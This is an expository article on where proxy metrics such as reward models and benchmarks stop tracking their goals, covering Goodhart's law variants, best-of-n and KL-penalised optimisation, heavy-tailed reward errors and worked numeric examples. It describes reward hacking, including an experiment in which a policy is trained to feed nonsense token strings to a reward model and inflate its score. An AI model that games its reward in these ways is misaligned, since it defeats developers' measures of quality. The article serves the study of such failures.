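# Where proxy metrics hold: the domain of validity of reward models and benchmarks

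## What a proxy is and what it means for one to hold within a range

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot measure or cannot afford to measure. Machine learning depends on proxies at almost every step. Nobody can directly measure how helpful an answer is or how skilled a language model is at programming, so developers train and compare models on numbers that should rise and fall with helpfulness or skill, such as the output of a network trained to predict human preferences or the percentage of questions a model gets right on a published test. The quantity people want more of is the *goal*, written G, and the number used in its place is the proxy, written M.

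A proxy usually agrees with its goal only over some range of behaviour, and only while nobody optimises it too hard. Beyond those limits, raising the metric M can leave the goal G unchanged or reduce it. The range is the proxy's *domain of validity*, and it depends on what the proxy is used for.

### Reward models and benchmarks

A *reward model* is a network that scores outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer, over a large set of prompts. They then train a network r that maps a prompt x and an answer y to one number. The usual recipe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

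P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. This is why Wang and colleagues call the reward an "uncalibrated scalar".

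A reward model is one kind of *grader*, meaning any program, test suite or model that scores outputs automatically. Other graders run unit tests on code or compare a final answer with an answer key. These look more objective, but they also have gaps. For example, a grader that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Its score, often the percentage of tasks solved, applies to a whole model rather than to a single output, as a reward does. The benchmark is meant to measure an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that extends far beyond the tasks in the set. *Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

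### How hard someone pushes

A language model is a *policy*, a rule π that assigns a probability to each possible output y for a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before optimisation. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly developers select or train for a high M. There are two standard ways to apply it.

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change, and a larger n optimizes harder against the proxy.

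Training changes the model itself, and to say how far it has changed researchers use the *KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum is over outputs y and is then averaged over prompts, giving a divergence in nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows large when π often produces outputs that π_ref almost never would. For example, if π always gives an output that has probability 0.02 under π_ref, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

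Best-of-n has a distance too. It multiplies the weight of an output at quantile u of the proxy's ranking by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and if no single output carries much probability the divergence works out at ln n − (n−1)/n, whichever proxy does the ranking. That is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. (Where single outputs do carry a lot of probability, the distance is smaller.)

The usual training objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback trades the proxy against this distance. It looks for the policy that maximises

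E[M(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation is over outputs of π and β is the price of a nat. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats the penalty as an adjustment cost, like those in models of choice, and derives the solution: each output's new probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(M(x, y)/β). A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. As β shrinks, the policy piles onto whatever has the highest M. G appears nowhere in the formula. The penalty limits how far the policy goes and has no bearing on whether it goes towards the goal.

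Pressure on a benchmark is harder to quantify. It builds as developers keep the training recipes and model versions that score well and drop the others.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The worry about proxies under pressure is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets as an intermediate step towards controlling inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, the British economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. He therefore remarked at a Reserve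 Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that any regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He writes that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version drops Goodhart's "tend to", and neither version specifies how far a measure can be optimised before it stops being useful. Taken literally, Strathern's would rule out reward models, since they are built to serve as targets. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, point to later formal work that separates the cases where optimising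 a proxy helps the intended goal from those where it does harm.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants by mechanism. In its basic set-up, a regulator cannot see the goal G, so it admits only states of the world in which the metric M exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold is a form of selection pressure and is enough by itself to cause the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant also requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and the adversarial variant requires other people to act on it.

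*Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high M selects for noise as well. The student with the top mark in an exam is probably good and probably also had a lucky day. Central banks that picked the aggregate with the tightest past fit may have run into the same thing before they controlled anything. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this effect, but in their simple version, with normally distributed noise, it is mild: a high M still predicts a higher G, only less high than M itself. (The comfort can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme values are more common than any exponential decay allows.)

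In the *extremal* case, selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G does not hold. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was designed for, so the measured wind no longer predicts storm damage as it did on calmer days. A second form can occur even when the instrument is accurate. Someone fits a simple curve to ordinary data, where the terms it leaves out are too small to notice, and selection then moves to values where those terms are large.

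In the *causal* case, someone changes the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the marks raises M without teaching anyone anything.

In the *adversarial* case, other people respond to the choice of proxy to further their own goals. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who fits a linear scoring rule to clean past records and publishes it. Later applicants want a high score and can distort their data. If distorting an item by an amount a costs c·a²/2, an applicant will shift an item with coefficient b by b/c, which raises the predicted score by b²/c and leaves the true outcome unchanged. Applicants therefore distort the items with the largest coefficients most. In this simple case, the statistician can correct the rule by subtracting the sum of those gains from everyone's score,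 provided the cost of distortion is known.

The four variants often occur together. For reward models, the extremal variant is the closest to Wang and colleagues' account. In their account, high reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then moves the policy to kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial marks of quality determine the score.

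### Three outputs, worked through

An appendix to Gans's paper gives a small example in which a model can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C. True quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy is 0.6 times that quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the raters happened to reward, such as a confident tone. The feature has the value 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C.

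| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks excellent on the reference policy's own outputs, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. Given two different answers sampled from the model, it would pick the better one 92% of the time, because nearly every such pair is A against B. The two comparisons it gets wrong both involve C.

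Gans uses the example for KL-penalised training and gives no figures for best-of-n. Those figures, like the correlation and the 92%, are our own arithmetic on his numbers. C has the highest proxy score, so best-of-n returns C whenever C turns up among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if all n draws are B, with probability 0.49ⁿ. In every other case, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ, it returns A. Expected true quality is therefore

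0.4·(1 − 0.98ⁿ) + 0.9·(0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6·0.49ⁿ = 0.4 + 0.5·0.98ⁿ − 0.3·0.49ⁿ

and the same steps with the proxy scores give an expected proxy of 0.64 − 0.02·0.98ⁿ − 0.14·0.49ⁿ.

| n | Chance of returning C | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Expected proxy | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 1.01 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
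| 64 | 73% | 2.45 | 0.635 | 0.537 |

Two terms in the formula have opposite effects on quality as n grows. The 0.49ⁿ term is the chance of being stuck with B, and it is nearly zero by n = 4, where quality peaks. The 0.98ⁿ term is the chance of not having drawn C yet, and it keeps shrinking slowly. At n = 18 quality is still slightly better than for a single unselected draw (0.748 against 0.743), and from n = 19 it is worse. The proxy score M rises throughout. The range after n = 4, where M rises while G falls, is called *overoptimisation*. Returning C is *reward hacking*, a gain in proxy score that does not serve the goal.

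Quality also rises and then falls when training with the KL penalty. As β decreases, expected quality climbs to about 0.862 near β = 0.035, falls to 0.784 at β = 0.01, and drops below its starting value once β is under about 0.008. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only C, which has quality 0.4. Experiments on real reward models have found a similar rise and fall, usually with a *gold reward*, a stronger fixed scorer, as a stand-in for the goal.

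### Accurate enough for what

Wang and colleagues count a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective would rank outputs. By this definition, almost every learned proxy is misspecified, since one inverted pair is enough. The proxy in the example is misspecified too, but it is still worth using for best-of-4. They also define a proxy gap, true reward minus proxy reward, which counts errors that do no harm. A has the largest gap in the example (0.9 against 0.62), even though it is the answer one wants.

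M's domain of validity for a stated use is the set of outputs, policies or models, together with the strengths of optimisation, over which M is accurate enough for that use. The same three answers show how much this domain can vary between uses.

Suppose two existing models both give C 2% of the time but differ in how often they give A and B. The proxy will always rank the better one higher, because each percentage point moved from B to A raises true quality by 0.003 and the proxy by 0.0014. Neither developer trained on M, so neither model has drifted towards C. But a third model trained hard to score well on the proxy would be worse than both. So a good record at ranking finished models is weak evidence that a measure will still track quality when used as a training target.

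M ranks A above B correctly but is wrong about the absolute quality of both. That error doesn't matter for picking the better of the two, but it does when someone uses M to estimate absolute quality. If a product team wants to show users only answers with at least a 70% chance of being acceptable, it might set its cut-off at M = 0.7. The filter would then reject everything, including A, whose true chance is 90%.

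Even within best-of-n, the limit depends on what counts as holding. The proxy holds up to n = 18 if selection only has to beat a single draw, but only up to n = 4 if each extra draw has to improve the result.

These limits depend on how rare C is. If C is ten times rarer, with probability 0.002 and A and B at 0.499 each, best-of-n stays ahead of a single draw until n = 180. The proxy's accuracy on pairs from the reference policy rises from 92% to 99%. The policy with the highest possible proxy score is still the one that always answers C.

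## Selecting on error and why its tails matter

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy M equals the goal G plus an error, which can be positive or negative. The error may average zero over the reference policy's outputs, so that M is right on average when nobody selects among them. But a high error helps an output reach the top of the ranking, so the selected outputs have a positive error on average. Decision analysts use the term *optimiser's curse* for the resulting tendency of selected outputs to be worse than their scores suggest.

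The share of a high M that is error depends on how often the goal and the error take extreme values, and on whether the two are related.

### Gaussian goal and Gaussian error

Suppose the goal and the error are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. M then has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with G is a + c. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the average goal among outputs whose M exceeds a high threshold m:

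E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this equals 0.8m. Four fifths of a high score comes from the goal and one fifth from error, however high the threshold is. The table gives exact values for this case, which we calculated ourselves.

| Outputs kept | Average M | Average G | Correlation of G and M among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 5.96 | 4.77 | 0.53 |
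| Top one in a million | 11.06 | 8.85 | 0.35 |

The goal keeps rising while the correlation falls. The selected scores bunch just above the threshold, but the goal still scatters around 0.8M as widely as before, so the small remaining differences in M predict little. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this correlation goes to zero in the limit whatever the covariance, at a rate of about 4.47/m in this example. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already shown that the decline is extremely slow for independent errors. Someone who studies only the finalists, and finds that M hardly predicts quality among them, may wrongly conclude that selecting on M was useless.

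The covariance between goal and error changes how much of a high score reflects the goal. With a = 4 and b = 1, a covariance of +1 lowers the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. If a + c is negative, the coefficient is negative and selection lowers the goal. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a coefficient of −0.25. This can only happen when the error varies more than the goal. But a + c is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy over all outputs, so the proxy was already negatively correlated with the goal before selection, and an ordinary sample would show it. In the Gaussian case, a proxy that rises with the goal on ordinary outputs never becomes harmful under selection.

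### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Heavy-tailed error is one reason that selecting for a high M can fail. When two independent Gaussian quantities have a very large sum, both are usually large. When only one of two independent quantities is heavy-tailed, a very large sum usually comes from an extreme value of that one. So if M is the goal plus an independent error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, an output with a very large M usually has a very large error and an ordinary goal value.

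*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers rely on the KL penalty to keep reward errors from doing damage. It proves that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The proof builds such a policy by making very rare, very high rewards slightly less rare. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Under the reference policy, an error above one million turns up once in a trillion outputs. Now raise that probability to 10/t, which is one in 100,000, and leave the relative probabilities of all other outputs alone. The mean error goes up by at least 10, because 10/t of the outputs now contribute more than t each. The boosted outputs cost

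(10/t) · ln[(10/t) / (1/t²)] = 10⁻⁵ · ln 10⁷ ≈ 0.00016 nats

and the slight thinning of all the others brings the total down to 0.00015 (our arithmetic). At t = one billion the same lift costs about 0.0000002 nats. By going further out, one can buy any gain in M at any price.

The new policy behaves like the old one on all but one output in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues show that if the goal G is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's value as the KL divergence goes to zero. M can therefore rise without limit while G stays where it was, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Increasing the coefficient β doesn't prevent this. Even when β is 10,000 per nat, the policy above incurs a penalty of 1.5 for a gain of at least 10.

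The trick depends entirely on the tail of the error distribution. If the error exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same trick at t = one million would take about 10 nats. With a standard Gaussian error, it would take about five million nats.

The theorem also applies to language models because a model generates text by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy with the right token probabilities can therefore produce any reweighting of finished texts.

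For light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal, Kwa and colleagues prove instead that the expected goal grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero, provided the goal has no upper limit. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(M/β), which equals exp(G/β) · exp(error/β). Since the error is independent of the goal, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of G, and the goal rises exactly as it would if G itself were the reward, as long as both factors have finite averages. In the Gaussian example with a = 4 and b = 1, M rises by 10 and G by 8 at a KL divergence of ten nats.

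It is less clear whether real training would find these policies with high reward and low divergence. Kwa and colleagues point out that they are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training without a cap on divergence might well increase both reward and divergence, possibly advancing the true goal too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, as some implementations do. Their argument, which is informal and unproven, considers three properties of a policy: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. With the divergence fixed, a policy can make its hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. Once the reward is already large, lowering quality loses much less reward than hacking less often. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed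 reward rules out the catastrophe, though clipping the reward causes problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Best-of-n is much less exposed to the version of this failure that needs little divergence. It can multiply an output's probability by at most n, so raising the probability of an error from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 takes at least ten million draws, a divergence of about 15 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound. If the reward's tail falls like exp(−x^θ), the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). Selection can still fail to improve the goal, however. Kwa and colleagues also studied simple selection, which keeps everything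 above a threshold, and found that when an independent error has a regular heavy tail and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value of what is kept returns to its unselected level as the threshold rises.

### Benign, weak and strong outcomes

"Goodhart's law" covers outcomes of very different severity, from a proxy becoming less informative to its pursuit ruining the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish these outcomes by what happens as the threshold m rises towards its maximum.

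| Case | Correlation of G and M above the threshold | Average goal above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Goes to its minimum |

The Gaussian example is benign. By these definitions, every strong case is also a weak one, provided the goal can vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had defined the terms differently in 2024, calling the effect weak when the correlation among the top scorers went to about zero and strong when it became negative. The difference matters when comparing results, because a negative correlation among the top scorers doesn't by itself mean that the goal ends up at its minimum.

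El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the difference with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error is exponentially distributed, the average goal rises and then levels off as M increases, because the amount by which an exponential error exceeds a threshold has the same distribution whatever the threshold. If the error follows a power law, the average goal rises close to 1, then drops sharply and ends at 0.5, the value for no selection at all. The correlation turns negative during the drop. This negative correlation made the example a strong case in 2024, but it is a weak one by the 2025 definitions because 0.5 is well above the minimum.

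From these examples, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough warning that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between the goal and the proxy. For ρ = 0.9 that fraction is 48%, and for ρ = 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require ρ = 0.99995. The rule comes from examples with a bounded goal and a thick-tailed error and doesn't generalise far; if it did, it would rule out most uses of proxies. When they give the goal a power-law tail too, but a thinner one than the error's, the problem starts at about one candidate in four million, rather than the one in 256 given by the rule. If the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1. The overall correlation is therefore little help in predicting where selection stops working unless one also knows the tails.

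### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is rarely plausible for a reward model. When an answer is padded with confident nonsense, the padding makes the answer worse and also helps inflate its score, so the error depends on the answer's quality. There is less theory for cases without independence, and the known examples are mostly discouraging.

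Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum. The goal is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and outputs with a low goal tend to have large errors. In the simplest version, an output with goal g has an error above x (for x ≥ 1) with probability exp(−g·(x^(b−1) − 1)). Averaged over all outputs, the error then has a power-law tail, 1/x^(b−1), with a larger b meaning a lighter tail. An error far out in the tail is likely only if g is close to zero, so the outputs with the highest M are almost all worthless:

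E[G | M > m] ≈ 1/m^(b−1)

For m = 10, the average goal drops from 1 to 0.01 if b = 3 and to 0.001 if b = 4. So the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress this because it reverses the pattern for independent errors, where a heavier tail does more damage.

But the reversal depends on measuring optimisation by the threshold. About 1% of outputs clear m = 10 when b = 3, and about 0.1% when b = 4. Keeping the top 1% gives an average goal of about 0.01 in both cases (our arithmetic), because changing b stretches the scale of the errors but leaves the order of the top outputs almost unchanged. Best-of-n uses only the order, so the weight of the tail makes practically no difference to it here. The average goal is low because low goals are linked to large errors.

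Checking that the error is small and unbiased at every level of quality is not enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is somewhat thicker where the goal is worse. As selection on M becomes stricter, the average value of the goal falls toward minus infinity.

Dependence between the goal and the error can cause trouble even without heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high M nearly always comes from a goal in that range with a large error, because this is far more common than an extreme goal. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the average goal at 0. Our calculation gives 1, because selecting for high M favours goals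 near the top of the range. With either limit, the average goal stops improving as M rises, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would keep growing without bound.

The same thing can happen on problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct answers get normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones μ_w and σ_w. At small n the means matter most, and at large n the spreads do. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. The incorrect side catches up at a scale of roughly

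n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With a gap of 1 between the means and σ_c = 1, n* is about 3,000 if σ_w is 1.25 and about 7 if σ_w is 1.5. The formula is a leading-order approximation, so it doesn't give the exact best n, but the difference is large. The two reward models would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary test, since they prefer the correct answer in 73% and 71% of pairs (again our arithmetic). Yano and colleagues report that real reward-model scores were consistent with their predictions.

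### Measurements of reward-model tails

Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat generated, each at most 133 tokens long.

To judge the tails, they compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the *Hill estimator*, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k highest scores to the (k+1)th highest. If the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−1/h), the estimate settles near h as k varies, whereas for a light tail it doesn't settle. The 1/t² tail above would give 0.5.

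The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's on the generated text. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the higher values but fluctuated among the lower ones. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail and gave more weight to the generated text, since a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens. An estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence either way, because a standard normal distribution gives about 0.16 at two standard deviations, and adding a constant to every reward shifts the estimate without changing any predicted preference.

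Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored about 2.2, against a base of 0.3, and had a log-probability of around −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward and would be 13.35 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million draws to reach that distance, but would gain far more reward. The search found nothing like the gains in the theorem, which come with almost no divergence from the reference policy.

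This is decent evidence that ordinary samples from these two models have light tails, but weaker evidence about the errors, because the tests measured M and the theorems concern M − G. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed M with a heavy-tailed error would require the goal's tail to cancel the error's, which they think unlikely. But they concede that, with more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, a stronger search might find worse ones. Earlier experiments had also found overoptimisation in small reward models, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors depend on the goal. They leave open that better searches would find heavy tails in open models too, or that the models in those earlier experiments had heavy-tailed errors.

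Newer measurements on ordinary samples also suggest light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, on answers to problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In nine examples beyond the first two, the full distributions were skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fitted a Gaussian tail well. That fit doesn't establish the tail's shape at one output in a trillion. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompt the models were built for.

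"Heavy-tailed" doesn't always mean the same thing in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies the Hill estimator to each prompt separately, after mapping rewards into the range from 0 to 1. There, "heavy-tailed" means that many responses score close to the maximum. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues.

Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested them on toxicity prompts using two scorers, neither of which was a reward model. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. A toxicity classifier's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. When Zhou removed the bounds with a logit transform,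 the indices fell to around zero. One comparison between two models passed every other check at one threshold but failed at the neighbouring ones.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two indices takes about 1,570 scores beyond the threshold for each, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. By the same formula, distinguishing an index of 0.10 from zero takes about 785 such scores, and Kwa and colleagues' samples are barely large enough for that. Zhou also notes that the artefact from bounded scores doesn't affect their samples, because they used raw rewards. But they did not fit a parametric tail model or formally test whether it was stable across thresholds.

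Since ordinary rewards looked light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues made them heavy on purpose. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model, replacing each reward r with sign(r)·|r|^κ for κ between 1 and 10. The transformation keeps the order of the outputs, so pairwise accuracy stays the same and best-of-n would return the same answers. KL-penalised training reacted very differently. With κ at 6 or more, the proxy generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. (A stricter penalty than KL avoided the collapse.)

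In a second experiment, the extreme scores came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model whose top scores had looked Gaussian on mathematics answers. They fed the policy's raw token codes into the reward model without the prompt, so the policy could find high-scoring strings that were nonsense as text. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became much thicker than a normal distribution's. The targeted reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A tail thicker than normal isn't necessarily heavy in the strict sense, and few deployed systems accept raw token codes. But the tail of a reward model's scores depends on which policy writes the outputs, and a sample drawn before optimisation shows the tail only for the reference policy.

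## Trade-offs that appear when resources or options run out

Even without noise or heavy tails, a proxy M can fail if it measures one part of the goal perfectly and ignores the rest. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the old story of Soviet nail factories that had a target for the number of nails. A badly run factory can make more nails without making worse ones. Once it has used up that slack, it can only make more by making them smaller, and a manager judged on number alone ends up with tiny, useless nails. The count is still accurate, but a higher count no longer means more useful nails. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, caused here by limits on what the factory can make.

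### The disc example

Readers' comments under the essay contain a very simple version. Someone may choose any point (x, y) with x² + y² ≤ 1. The goal is x + y, but y is hard to measure, so the proxy is x. They start at (0, 0.6) and raise x, changing y only when they must to stay within the disc. The table also includes a second goal, x + 3y, which gives more weight to the unmeasured y. We calculated the figures ourselves.

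| Point | Proxy x | Goal x + y | Goal x + 3y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6), the start | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (0.8, 0.6), where the path meets the edge | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| (1, 0), the highest x | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Inside the disc, x can increase without reducing y. At (0.8, 0.6), y falls by 1.33 units per unit of x, and this rate rises as x increases further. The last 0.2 increase in x reduces y by 0.6. For the goal x + y, the end of the path is worse than the middle but better than the start. For the goal x + 3y, the end is worse than the start.

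The goal can keep rising after a path reaches the edge. A path from (0, 0.9) meets the edge at x = 0.44, where y falls by only 0.48 per unit of x gained. The goal x + y rises along the edge from 1.34 to 1.41 at x = 0.71, then falls. The domain of validity ends where the loss in y starts to lower the goal by more than the gain in x raises it.

The first commenter required x² + y² to equal a constant. The reply changed this to an inequality, because x looks like a good proxy for x + y only if there is an interior where x can rise without y falling. If ordinary outputs are spread evenly over the unit disc, x has a correlation of 0.71 with x + y. But on the edge between (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), x + y falls as x rises, so x ranks every pair of points in the wrong order.

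The same limit applies to best-of-n. If outputs are spread evenly over the upper half of the disc, the average of x + y among outputs with a given x is x + ½√(1 − x²). This peaks at 1.12 when x = 0.89 and falls to 1 at x = 1. The error M − G is −y, which is bounded and so has no heavy tail, but it depends on x because y must be small when x is close to 1.

How soon optimising a proxy causes losses elsewhere depends on the starting point. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that a randomly chosen factory would probably show no loss at first, since a change that increases the number of nails is as likely to improve their size as to harm it. But working systems tend to start at a *Pareto optimum*, where improving one thing means giving up some of another, because people have usually already made the improvements that nobody objects to. Pushing the proxy then makes something else worse immediately,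 although the goal may still rise for a while. For example, a factory with a culture of needless perfectionism would gain from making more nails. The essay offers no measurements, but its argument is a good reason to be careful with tests that start from random behaviour.

### Proxies that cover only some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general problem. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L. Their model makes the following assumptions:

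- The goal U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound.
- The proxy is a continuous, strictly increasing function of only some of the attributes.
- The optimiser moves through feasible states by any route, and the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

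They first prove that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have settled at the proxy's maximum.

Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the loss to be unbounded under every incomplete proxy. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and a goal value of at least u is *compact* (closed and bounded) when the lower bounds on attributes are ignored. If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy pushes the goal to u or below, however low u is, as long as the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

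The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y can't go below 0, maximising x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If y can go as low as −10, by our arithmetic x rises to 4.32 and the goal falls from 4.25 to −5.7. Lowering the limit on y any further would add less than 0.001 to x, but maximising x would still push y to that limit.

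### Which assumptions do the work

The unlimited loss depends on the strictly increasing cost, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration shows. A site that recommends content has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The goal is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. We chose a starting point of 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of the other two, for a total of 16. As the site shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others are at 0.

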